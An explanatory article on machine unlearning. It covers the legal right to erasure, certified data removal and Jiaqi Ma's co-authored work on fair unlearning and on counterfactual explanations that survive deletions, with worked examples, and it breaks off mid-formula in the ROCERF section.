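# Jiaqi Ma's work on machine unlearning and fair data removal

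## What does it mean to delete a person's data from a trained model?

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it no longer reflects chosen training examples. Researchers took it up largely because privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand that their personal data be erased, and a model trained on that data is hard to edit afterwards. Jiaqi Ma of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has co-written three papers on the problem.

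Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a model trained on the records of 100,000 past customers, including their income, existing debt, payment history, and whether they repaid. A former customer now asks the bank to erase her data. An engineer deletes her row from the database within minutes, but the credit model does not change, because it doesn't use the database to score applicants. It uses only a list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that were computed from the records during training. A simple credit model has one weight per feature, and training picks the weights that minimize the total prediction error over all records. Her record contributed one term to that total and shifted every weight slightly. Every other customer's record did the same, so the engineer can't remove her data by deleting a particular weight.

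A person's data is easier to find in a few kinds of model. France's data protection authority, CNIL, points out in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that support vector machines, an older type of classifier, can hold some training examples explicitly among their parameters, where an engineer can find them. In neural networks, each record's contribution is spread across the parameters, and researchers are still working on methods for tracing it.

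The dependable remedy is to delete the row and retrain the model from scratch on the remaining 99,999 records. For the bank's simple model, this might take minutes. The computation needed grows with the size of the model and the number of requests, and Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, consider retraining after every request infeasible for companies with many large models and for organisations with few resources. Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that finding everything to delete can also be a lot of work when training sets run to trillions of words.

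An organisation can collect requests and retrain periodically instead of after each one, which CNIL accepts. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) normally has one month to respond, and can extend that by two months when requests are complex or numerous. A bank that refits its credit model every quarter could just about meet the extended deadline. For small models, batching therefore removes much of the need for more sophisticated methods.

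### What the law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains the right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten. It obliges a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists six of them in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

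- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

A controller can refuse a request under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The former customer could argue that the bank no longer needs her file, and the bank could answer that another statute requires it to keep loan records for some years. One national regulator told the EDPB that in most of the complaints it received, the controller could lawfully refuse. A controller that wrongly ignores a request risks a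 fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code lets consumers ask a business to delete any personal information it has collected from them, according to the text in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*. The business must then delete the information from its records and notify its service providers. It has 45 to 90 days to do this. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) contrasts this deadline with the technical difficulty of removing anything from a model.

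### How regulators and scholars apply it to models

Legislators wrote these rules with databases in mind, so applying them to a model first requires deciding whether it contains personal data at all. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to a model that passes this test. A credit model with thirty weights, trained on data from 100,000 customers, would probably have a good chance of passing, and a large neural network a much weaker one.

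If the model fails the test, CNIL holds that people can exercise their rights against the model as well as the dataset. Sources disagree about what the controller must then do. Juliussen and colleagues argue in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that a person can demand full retraining because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. CNIL's 2024 text more cautiously says that the controller should consider retraining whenever the burden is not disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and what harm a leak would do. CNIL issued new recommendations in February 2025, and Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, in *Models in the dark* (2026), quote CNIL as accepting that a controller may in principle reject a request because retraining costs so much. A practitioner article from IAPP, *Why erasure requests don’t require model retraining*, goes further and defends the practice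 of leaving already trained models unchanged after individual requests, though it concedes that no enforcement case has tested this.

The argument for compulsory retraining assumes too much, because some unlearning methods come with proofs, at least for simple models. Those proofs usually establish that the updated model is close to the retrained one, and the legal question is whether that is enough. The Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* calls it debatable whether an approximation meets a standard of complete and permanent erasure. REFLECT-ML, a Stockholm University project, starts from the opposite view, that removing every trace of a record often exceeds what the law requires.

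The EDPB came closest to an answer in its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping. The guidelines cover sensitive data that developers of generative AI collect unintentionally, so they apply to a bank's credit model only by analogy. When such data appears in a system's output, the EDPB (2026) wants the controller to block it at once, for example with output filters, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that unlearning algorithms may replace both filters and retraining if they can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", but it does not define a guarantee. A critic in the National Law Review objected that filters only hide the data, which stays in the weights.

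Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, argue that unlearning may formally comply with privacy law without achieving its purpose, because even a model indistinguishable from a retrained one may contain patterns that reveal something about the person. Genetic data is the clearest example because relatives share much of their DNA, so a model can still reflect a family's traits after one member's record is removed. But this objection applies equally to retraining. A model trained from scratch without the customer's record may still predict her behaviour well from the records of people like her, which no method of deletion can prevent.

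### Exact, approximate and certified

The technical literature takes the retrained model as its standard. Exact unlearning produces the same model that retraining would or, where training involves chance, gives each possible model the same probability that retraining would. Planning for deletion in advance can reduce the computation this requires. In a scheme called SISA, the bank would split its 100,000 records into 20 groups of 5,000, train a separate small model on each, and combine their predictions. When the customer asks for erasure, the bank retrains only the small model whose group contained her, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining them all. The drawback, as Liu explains, is that large models benefit from being trained on all the data together.

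Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights to bring them near those that retraining would give. Many such methods are rules of thumb with no proof behind them. Certified removal is the stricter kind. Oesterling and colleagues use the following definition, which they take from earlier work and call statistical indistinguishability. Let D be the training data, R the record to delete, A the training procedure and M the unlearning procedure. For every dataset D, every single record R in it and every set T of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

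Pr[ M(A(D), D, R) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D∖R) ∈ T ] + δ

Pr[ A(D∖R) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(A(D), D, R) ∈ T ] + δ

For any collection of models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in that collection is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two swapped. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two chances, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that matters mostly for very unlikely outcomes. When both are zero, the two procedures have identical probabilities, which is exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.0001, and retraining produces a model in some collection 20% of the time, then unlearning must do so between about 18% and 22% of the time. Somebody who sees only the final model therefore learns very little about which procedure produced it.

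The definition uses probabilities, so training and unlearning both have to involve chance. If training always gave one fixed list of weights and unlearning gave a slightly different one, an observer could tell them apart every time. Certified methods therefore add random noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The guarantee has limits that matter for the legal argument. Many of the proofs cover only models with a convex training objective, meaning that the error forms a bowl with one lowest point. Logistic regression, a common choice for credit scoring, has this property, but deep neural networks do not. The guarantee also weakens as deletions accumulate. It does not protect against someone who queried the model both before and after the deletion. Graßhoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers used the difference to identify whose record was deleted,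 or even to reconstruct it. Exact unlearning has the same weakness. Someone also has to choose ε. Liu asks who decides what level is sufficient, and neither Article 17 nor section 1798.105 specifies a number.

### Measuring fairness between two groups

A bank must avoid discrimination as well as honour deletion requests, and these duties can conflict. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that unlearning may affect some subgroups more than others, and so conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness. To check for this, Ma and co-authors use equalized odds, which requires two groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. For the bank, the true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would default. The figures below are invented.

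| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 200 | 100 |
| Approved among them | 160 | 68 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 50 |
| Approved among them | 20 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.12 |

This model violates equalized odds, since a reliable applicant has an 80% chance of approval in group a and only 68% in group b. The absolute equalized odds difference (AEOD) expresses the size of the violation as the average of the two gaps:

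AEOD = ½ ( |0.80 − 0.68| + |0.20 − 0.12| ) = ½ (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.10

Zero is the best score. Because the score is an average, a model with a gap of 0.20 in one rate and none in the other would also score 0.10. The score does not show which group fares worse.

### Ma's papers and research direction

Ma is an assistant professor in the School of Information Sciences at Illinois and came there from a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Ma now also signs as Jiaqi W. Ma; other researchers share the name. On a personal research page, Ma asks how to turn "regulatory principles such as explainability, fairness, privacy" into working methods. Ma also helped organise the first Workshop on Regulatable Machine Learning, at the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

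The earliest of the three papers, *Towards Bridging the Gaps Between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (ICML 2023), is by Satyapriya Krishna, Ma and Himabindu Lakkaraju, with Krishna and Ma as equal contributors. It is about finding advice for rejected applicants that stays valid after training data is later deleted. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (AISTATS 2024), by Alex Oesterling, Ma, Flavio Calmon and Lakkaraju, gives a method for deleting records from a model trained to be fair. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (NeurIPS 2025), by Yiwen Tu, Pingbang Hu and Ma, is about how to score unlearning methods.

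Ma also works on data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior, and, with Junwei Deng, has proposed a royalty model for platforms that generate music. Attribution and deletion both depend on how the model would differ if it had been trained without a given example. With a reliable estimate that took little compute, the bank could tell how far the customer's record had moved the model's weights, and so how much there was to undo.

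## How can a model trained to be fair forget one person?

For an ordinary credit model, an engineer can estimate how far one customer's record moved the weights without retraining. The training objective is a sum with one term per person, so the engineer can use that customer's term to estimate her effect. A model trained to be fair has an extra term that compares people in one group with people in the other, and her record enters many of those comparisons. Oesterling and colleagues extended the estimate to such a model and proved that the result is close to that of retraining if the objective is convex.

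### Removing one term from a sum

The method they extended comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Training stops at the lowest point of the objective, where its gradient (the list of its slopes, one per weight) is zero. The customer's gradient and everyone else's combined gradient therefore cancel exactly. Once she leaves, the gradient that remains is minus hers. That gives the direction of the new lowest point, and the curvature of the objective gives the distance. A Newton step combines the two:

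θ⁻ = θ\* + H⁻¹Δ

Here θ\* is the list of trained weights and θ⁻ is the updated list. H is the Hessian, a table of the objective's curvatures on the remaining data. Δ is the customer's gradient plus her share of a penalty on large weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, no penalty, and an error of ½(w − x)² on each record x. With records 2, 4 and 9, training sets w to their mean, 5. To delete the 9, the engineer computes the gradient of its error, 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature of the other two records' total error, which is 2. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and adding the result to w gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, the mean of 2 and 4. This step is exact because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of logistic regression's loss changes with the weights, so a single step lands slightly short of the new minimum or slightly past it.

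Other methods from the same period also assume the objective is a sum or average over individuals. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) restart gradient descent from the old weights and add noise before releasing the model. Gradient descent would also run on a fairness objective, but their proof relies on a bound on how far one person can move the minimum, which they derive from an average of individual losses. In *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020) approximate the Newton step with an amount of computation that does not grow with the dataset, but they do not provide a certificate of removal.

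### The fairness penalty

Oesterling and colleagues train a logistic regression model. Each person has a list of features x, a label y (1 for customers who repaid, 0 for those who defaulted) and a group, a or b. The model's score for a person is s = ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. It converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the bank approves applicants whose score is above zero. Training minimizes

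L(θ, D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + γ F(θ, D)

where

ℓ(θ, x, y) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

F(θ, D) = ( (1/(n_a n_b)) Σ_(i in a) Σ_(j in b) 1[yᵢ = yⱼ] (sᵢ − sⱼ) )²

The logistic loss ℓ penalizes confident wrong predictions. The size penalty, with strength λ, keeps the weights small. F is the fairness penalty, and γ sets its strength. To compute F, the engineer pairs every person in group a with every person in group b. If the two people have the same label, she records the difference between their scores; otherwise, she records zero. She then averages over all n_a × n_b pairs and squares the result.

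The penalty comes from *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari et al., 2017). They point out that a model that gives everybody the same score has no penalty. A very large γ therefore pushes training towards a model that is fair but useless for prediction.

Suppose three customers all repaid. Two are in group a, with scores 3 and 1, and one is in group b, with score 1. The two gaps are 2 and 0, their average is 1, and the penalty is 1² = 1. If the customer who scored 3 has her data deleted, only the gap of 0 remains and the penalty falls to 0. The fairness penalty had been pulling group a's scores down relative to group b's, but after the deletion it no longer does so at the same weights. An engineer who used the Δ of Guo and colleagues would remove the customer's prediction error but leave in place a correction for a gap that no longer exists.

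### The algorithm

Oesterling and colleagues first rewrite the squared average as a plain average, so that they can count what a deletion removes. Squaring a sum of pairs multiplies every pair by every pair, so each term now involves four people:

F(θ, D) = (1/|N|) Σ_((i,j,k,l) in N) 1[yᵢ = yⱼ](sᵢ − sⱼ) · 1[y_k = y_l](s_k − s_l)

N contains every combination in which i and k come from group a and j and l come from group b, and the same person may appear twice in a combination. The three customers give four combinations, with values 2 × 2, 2 × 0, 0 × 2 and 0 × 0, which again average 1. Deleting the customer who scores 3 removes three of the four combinations.

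The algorithm then computes the correction Δ. Writing D′ for the data without her and ∇ for the gradient, the correction is

Δ = ∇ℓ(θ\*, x, y) + λθ\* + γ [ n ∇F(θ\*, D) − (n − 1) ∇F(θ\*, D′) ]

The first two terms are the ones Guo and colleagues use. The bracket replaces the fairness term's old contribution, computed with her in the data, with the new one, computed without her. The factors n and n − 1 appear because the derivation multiplies the objective by the number of people, which turns the average loss into a sum.

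The formula is simpler than it looks. Subtract the gradient of (n − 1)L(θ, D′) from the gradient of nL(θ, D), both at θ\*. Everyone else's prediction errors cancel, and the difference is exactly Δ. But θ\* minimizes the objective on the full data, so the gradient of nL(θ, D) is zero there. Hence

Δ = −∇[(n − 1) L(θ\*, D′)]

Δ is minus the gradient of the remaining objective at the old solution, so the update θ⁻ = θ\* + H⁻¹Δ is an ordinary Newton step on the remaining data, starting from the old weights. Izzo and colleagues had already written the step this way for ordinary models. With a fairness penalty, the engineer can still take a Newton step but can't compute Δ from a single record, and a new proof is needed that the step ends close enough to the weights retraining would produce.

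The penalty F adds no curvature error of its own because it is quadratic in the weights, so its curvature is constant, as it was for squared error in the example with records 2, 4 and 9. All the remaining error comes from the logistic loss, although the penalty can increase that error by making the step longer.

A bank with 50,000 customers in each group has 2.5 billion cross-group pairs. Oesterling and colleagues process these pairs once, in advance, in O(n²) operations. Deleting k people then takes O(kn + k²) operations, because only pairs that include a deleted person change. This count excludes work that depends on the number of features. According to Guo and colleagues, inverting the Hessian at removal time takes O(d³) operations for d features, which is trivial for a credit model with thirty features.

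The bank could do the bookkeeping with less computation than Oesterling and colleagues do. The average gap depends only on how many people each group has with each label and on the sums of their features, so the bank could store those four counts and four sums. To delete the customer, it would subtract one from a count and her features from a sum, and the computation needed would not depend on n. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) uses a related idea to delete data from a fair clustering model. Institutions keep summaries for each group, and summaries that a deletion does not affect remain usable.

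The last ingredient is random noise, added before training. The bank draws a list b of normally distributed numbers, one per weight, with standard deviation σ, and adds b·θ to the objective. After the Newton step, the gradient of the remaining objective is a list of small numbers, u, instead of exactly zero. The updated weights are exactly those that retraining would produce with noise b − u instead of b. When u is small compared with σ, the two draws are almost equally likely, as certified removal requires.

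### How close to retraining?

Theorem 1 of Oesterling and colleagues limits the length of u, called the gradient residual, and converts it into the ε and δ of certified removal. Assume that every list of features has length at most 1, that each person's loss gradient has length at most g, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most ψ. For logistic loss g is 1 and ψ is ¼. If one person from group a is deleted, then

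residual ≤ ψ / (λ²(n − 1)) · ( 2g + ‖θ\*‖ · 8(n − 1)/n_a² )²

If the residual is at most ε′ and the noise has standard deviation σ = cε′/ε, the update achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). The constant c is written as k in the theorem, but here k already stands for the number of people deleted.

Oesterling and colleagues set δ to 0.0001, which gives c = √(2 ln 15,000) ≈ 4.39. With a residual of 0.1 and noise of 1, ε = 4.39 × 0.1 / 1 ≈ 0.44. If retraining produces a model in some collection 20% of the time, unlearning then produces one in that collection between about 13% and 31% of the time.

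The formula gives a residual of about 0.1 for a bank with 100,000 customers, two equal groups, moderate weights and λ = 0.01. The result is very sensitive to λ. On two of their three datasets, Oesterling and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, which would raise the bank's bound to about 1,000 and ε to about 4,400, too large to protect anyone. They therefore also compute a bound from the actual data and update, adapted from Guo and colleagues, and report whichever ε is lower. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues found that the data-based bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, and that the true residual was far lower still.

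Residuals also add up, so Guo and colleagues keep a running total of the bounds and retrain when it exceeds σε/c. With noise σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this limit is about 0.23. If each deletion adds 0.1, the bank could honour two requests and would have to retrain at the third. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) handles long series of requests by running a prescribed number of Newton updates for each. It also requires a strongly convex objective, one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive value.

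### Small groups

The fairness part of the bound, 8(n − 1)/n_a², depends on the size of the deleted person's group. The following calculations are not from the paper. In a bank with 100,000 customers, the term is 0.00032 if the person's group is half the data and 0.008 if it is a tenth. The term is 25 times larger for the smaller group, but in both cases it is negligible compared with 2g = 2.

However, the printed formula undercounts the four-person combinations removed when one person is deleted from group a. The proof uses n_b², but the correct number is (2n_a − 1)n_b². In the example with three customers, the paper counts one combination instead of three. The printed bound also omits the factor γ, which was 10 on two of the datasets.

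With the right count, the fairness term is about 16γn/n_a. At γ = 1, the term is 32 for a group that is half the data and 160 for one that is a tenth, so the ratio is 5 instead of 25. But the term now dominates the bound. If the weights have length 1 and λ is 0.01, the bank's bound rises from 0.1 to about 29 for equal groups, and to about 660 for a customer from the smaller group.

The error does not affect the data-based bound, because that bound uses the update the algorithm actually made. A bank should rely on it and ignore the worst-case formula. The corrected formula still shows that deletions from a small group are harder to certify, since each member accounts for a larger share of the comparisons.

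### How fair is the result?

Theorem 2 concerns AEOD, the average gap between the groups' true and false positive rates. In words, it is

AEOD after unlearning ≤ AEOD after fair retraining + C · v

Two linear models with nearly the same weights give different decisions only for applicants in a thin wedge between their cut-offs. The term v limits the wedge's share of the space of possible applicants and shrinks towards zero as n grows. The constant C describes how densely real applicants can be concentrated in any one region.

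The theorem limits how much less fair the updated model can be than a fairly retrained one, but it sets no absolute standard. If retraining gives an AEOD of 0.30 and the extra term is 0.01, the updated model's AEOD can be as high as 0.31. Whether 0.30 is acceptable depends on the data, γ and how well the penalty measures unfairness. Raising γ or adding more noise usually lowers accuracy, so a bank with a fixed accuracy target has to trade fairness against the strength of its deletion guarantee.

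The crowding assumption also fails if even one feature is a yes/no item, such as home ownership. It requires that no region's share of applicants exceed C times its share of the volume. A yes/no feature puts all applicants on two flat slices with no volume, so no finite C works. Credit files contain many such features, so for them the theorem is at best a guide to what to expect.

### When the penalty misses unfairness

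Oesterling and colleagues argue that the penalty directly optimizes for equalized odds because it compares people with the same label. The link is looser than that, because the gaps for the two labels can cancel, as in this small example, which is again not from the paper. Group a has one customer who repaid, with score 3, and one who defaulted, with score −1. Group b has one of each, both with score 1. The gap between the groups is 3 − 1 = 2 among those who repaid and −1 − 1 = −2 among those who defaulted, so the penalty is 0.

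The bank approves everyone with a score above zero. That includes both customers who repaid and the defaulter in group b, but not the defaulter in group a. The true positive rates are equal and the false positive rates are 0 and 1, so AEOD is ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. Training would have nothing to correct, and unlearning would reproduce the result.

Berk and colleagues had proposed a remedy in the same 2017 paper. Their hybrid penalty averages and squares the gaps for each label separately, which gives 2² + (−2)² = 8 in this example. It is also convex and quadratic in the weights, so the same Newton step should work with it. It would still miss some cases because it compares average scores rather than decisions. If all four customers had repaid, both groups would average 1 and the hybrid penalty would be 0, yet the bank would approve only half of group a and all of group b.

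### Beyond convex models

The proofs need a convex objective. Convexity and the size penalty together keep the curvature positive, so a small gradient means the weights are close to the retrained ones. In a deep neural network, neither the objective nor its fairness penalty is convex, because scores are no longer a weighted sum of fixed features.

For neural networks, Oesterling and colleagues point to a construction by Guo and colleagues, in which a network turns raw data into features and a linear model uses them to make the decision. The bank would train the network with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the outcome much. It would then use certified removal only for the linear model. The ε values of the two guarantees are added together, so a network with ε = 0.5 and a linear model with ε = 0.44 give 0.94 overall.

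Guo and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers. At an ε of about 0.1, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. A deletion took 0.27 seconds, while retraining took over an hour and a half. Their linear model had no fairness penalty, and Oesterling and colleagues tested only logistic regression, so neither group measured how fair such a combination would be.

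Later work has weakened the convexity requirement for ordinary objectives. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves a bound for Newton updates without assuming convexity, though the bound is looser than for convex models. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) also drops the assumption of smoothness, which limits how fast gradients can change. According to the survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most of the theory still covers convex objectives with few features relative to the number of people. When there are about as many features as people, as in genetics, one Newton step may not be enough even for a single deletion. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that accurate predictions then require at least two steps.

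## Does deletion leave fairness and earlier explanations intact?

The fairness theorem for unlearning compares the updated model with one retrained fairly. To see how close the two are in practice, Oesterling and colleagues deleted records from logistic regression models trained on three public datasets. The COMPAS model predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend, the Adult model predicts a person's income bracket, and the HSLS model, trained on a survey of high school students and their parents, predicts a student's academic year. Race defines the two groups in all three datasets. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured fairness, accuracy and speed, relying on the proof to establish that the deleted records were forgotten.

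### Fairness after random deletions

Oesterling and colleagues first deleted between 1% and 20% of the training records at random. They compared fair unlearning with fair retraining, and three ordinary unlearning methods with ordinary retraining. The three were Guo and colleagues' Newton step; PRU, a faster approximation by Izzo and colleagues; and SISA, which splits the data among several small models.

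On all three datasets, fair unlearning had nearly the same AEOD as fair retraining, though the difference grew as more people's data was deleted. The ordinary Newton step matched ordinary retraining just as closely. PRU and SISA varied a lot from run to run and sometimes produced larger gaps between the groups than retraining did.

Fair unlearning also had a lower AEOD than every ordinary method, by a wide margin on COMPAS. Most of that advantage comes from training. The ordinary methods started from models with no fairness penalty, and the Newton step left those models about as unfair as retraining would have. The experiment shows that the benefit of the penalty survives deletion, but not that ordinary unlearning makes a model less fair. A more informative comparison would have applied an ordinary Newton step to the fair model, with a correction based only on the deleted person's own prediction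 error. Without it, we can't tell how much the extra fairness terms in fair unlearning's correction matter in practice.

### When one group leaves

Random deletions keep each group's share of the data roughly constant, so Oesterling and colleagues also deleted data only from the majority (up to 20% of the data) or only from the minority (up to 10%). They worry about a feedback loop in which deletions make the model worse for a group, prompting more of its members to leave.

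Fair unlearning again stayed close to fair retraining and had the lowest AEOD. But on the Adult dataset, the ordinary methods became fairer as minority members' records were deleted. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that these records may have been outliers. A bank therefore can't assume that deleting a small group's records always widens the fairness gap.

Results also became unstable on Adult at 10%. The minority makes up only about a tenth of that dataset, so deleting 10% of all records removes nearly the whole group. The fairness penalty then compares thousands of majority members with a handful of people, and its value depends heavily on who those few are. Fair retraining varied as much as fair unlearning did, so the problem lies in the penalty. Oesterling and colleagues describe the model's performance at this point as drastically reduced, yet its overall accuracy, which barely reflects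 such a small group, was 81.6%, slightly above the 81.2% before any deletion.

The results also depend on the fairness measure. Two measures related to AEOD gave similar results. One compares the groups' overall approval rates, and the other compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval. The gap in accuracy between the groups was more erratic, and it was sometimes larger with the fair methods than with the ordinary ones. The penalty doesn't target that gap. Two groups can have the same error rate among reliable borrowers and the same error rate among defaulters, yet differ in overall accuracy because one group contains more defaulters.

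The privacy guarantee for these large deletions is also unclear. Oesterling and colleagues report ε for deletions of 100 people, but 20% of Adult is several thousand people, and their bound grows with the number deleted.

### Time and accuracy

The following results are for random deletions of 5% of the training data.

| | COMPAS | Adult | HSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, retraining | 3.50 s | 36.8 s | 15.0 s |
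| Time, fair unlearning | 0.17 s | 8.8 s | 6.0 s |
| Accuracy, ordinary retraining | 65.2% | 81.7% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy, PRU | 68.8% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy, fair retraining | 64.6% | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy, fair unlearning | 64.6% | 81.9% | 71.3% |

Fair unlearning was about 21 times as fast as retraining on COMPAS, 4 times on Adult and 2.5 times on HSLS. Inverting the Hessian, which an engineer can do in advance, took 0.18, 6.2 and 5.0 seconds respectively. Retraining took at most 40 seconds, so a bank with one such model would save little time.

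With the fairness penalty, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points on COMPAS and 1.1 on HSLS, and rose by 0.2 on Adult. Unlearning did not reduce accuracy further. Because unlearning aims to reproduce the retrained model, a large difference in accuracy in either direction is a failure. PRU therefore failed on COMPAS, where it was 3.6 points more accurate than ordinary retraining.

### What other studies found

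Researchers disagree about SISA. Koch and Soll (2023) argue in their paper's title that it "comes at the expense of minority classes". In machine learning, a class is usually a category that the model predicts, such as defaulters. If 200 of the bank's 100,000 customers had defaulted and the bank split its data into 20 parts, each small model would learn from only about ten defaulters.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023). They trained small neural networks on Adult, COMPAS and a bank's customer records, and compared SISA with retraining and with AmnesiacML. AmnesiacML stores the weight changes made by each batch of training data and subtracts the changes from any batch that contained deleted data. When deletions were spread evenly, fairness hardly changed under any method. When some groups deleted more than others, SISA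 was the fairest of the three. Oesterling and colleagues give a one-sided summary of this study when they cite it as evidence that unlearning can increase disparity.

These findings can all be true. SISA removes the deleted record completely, so any effect on fairness comes from splitting the data and combining the small models' votes. That effect could easily depend on the type of model and the groups compared. On Adult, for example, Zhang and colleagues compared men with women, while Oesterling and colleagues compared racial groups.

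Uneven deletion is the realistic case. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to ask for erasure. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) add that people may coordinate their requests, as when a guild of authors votes to withdraw its members' books. People may also react to earlier changes in the model. To study the worst case, Cianfarani and Cohen chose deletions using Shapley values, which estimate how much each record contributes to a model's performance. In image classification, these deletions damaged the model clearly more than random ones did. They measured errors rather than fairness, but their result suggests that a coordinated campaign could do more damage than the group deletions of Oesterling and colleagues, which were random within each group.

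Much of the later work on fairness concerns graphs, where a model learns from links between people as well as their individual records. Deleting one person from a social network also removes her links, which changes the model's inferences about her friends. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports that both exact and approximate unlearning can introduce bias. *FairGU* (2026) finds that several leading methods often leave a model less fair than ordinary graph learning does. Both papers also propose their own methods. Another method, FROG, edits the graph while updating the model. According to the survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025), it removes redundant links that hinder forgetting and adds links that keep the result fair.

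These results do not show how good the 2024 method is. The two graph papers compare their methods mainly with other graph methods, and FROG edits graph links, which a table of loan records does not contain. The fair clustering method in *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* is closer in approach, but it sorts people into clusters instead of predicting an outcome. Its largest savings came when a whole institution withdrew and the algorithm ran few rounds of refinement afterwards, but fewer rounds also left the worst-served group worse off.

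Making a model forget an entire group can also move its errors to a neighbouring group that nobody asked to change. Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget the category of young women. The model then tended to classify their faces as those of old women. This is weak evidence about the bank's case, because erasure requests normally concern individuals.

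### Advice that stops working

Deletions can also affect people who never asked for one. Suppose the bank rejects a borrower and gives her a counterfactual explanation: she would qualify if she earned 5,000 more a year. By the time she finds a job that pays that much, the bank has deleted other customers' data and updated its model. When she applies again, the new model may reject her.

The usual way of generating advice makes this likely because it finds the smallest change that earns approval, which puts the borrower right at the cut-off. Even a slight change in the model's weights can then cause her to be rejected again, along with many others who received similar advice.

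Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, studied how much harm a few deletions can do. For linear regression, deleting one person changes the weights by

d = (XᵀX)⁻¹ x · r / (1 − h)

Here X is the table of everyone's features, x is the deleted person's features, r is the model's error on her, and h measures how unusual her features are. The change in another applicant's score is at most the length of d times the length of that applicant's feature vector. An ordinary customer might have h = 0.01, which multiplies the effect by 1.01, while a very unusual one with h = 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Deleting someone is therefore most disruptive when her features are unusual and the model predicts her badly.

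Pawelczyk and colleagues used a greedy search to find damaging combinations of deletions. They tried deleting each person in turn, kept the deletion that invalidated the most advice, and then looked for the best second deletion to add to it. They tested this on records of law students and of homeowners with credit lines, where the advice aimed to raise a person's predicted score above the median.

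According to their abstract, two deletions can invalidate up to 95% of all advice, but in the main experiments, reaching 95% took about five deletions for linear models and nine for a model that approximates a very wide neural network. Both results are for deliberately chosen deletions. Random ones did much less damage, so a bank that receives a few unrelated requests should not expect most of its advice to fail.

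Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest leaving the most influential people out of the training data from the start. In initial tests, this lowered the invalidation rate by up to 6 percentage points. It also discards unusual customers, who may be underrepresented in the training data.

### How ROCERF makes advice more durable

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps Between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, change the advice given to rejected applicants rather than the training data. Their method, ROCERF, looks for the smallest change an applicant could make that would still earn approval after any k people had their data deleted. It does this without checking every possible deletion, which would be impractical. With 1,000 customers and k = 2, the bank would have to retrain the model for each of 499,500 possible pairs.

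**Estimate each person's influence.** For a proposed piece of advice x, meaning the borrower's features after she has followed it, the influence of customer i is

aᵢ(x) = β(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

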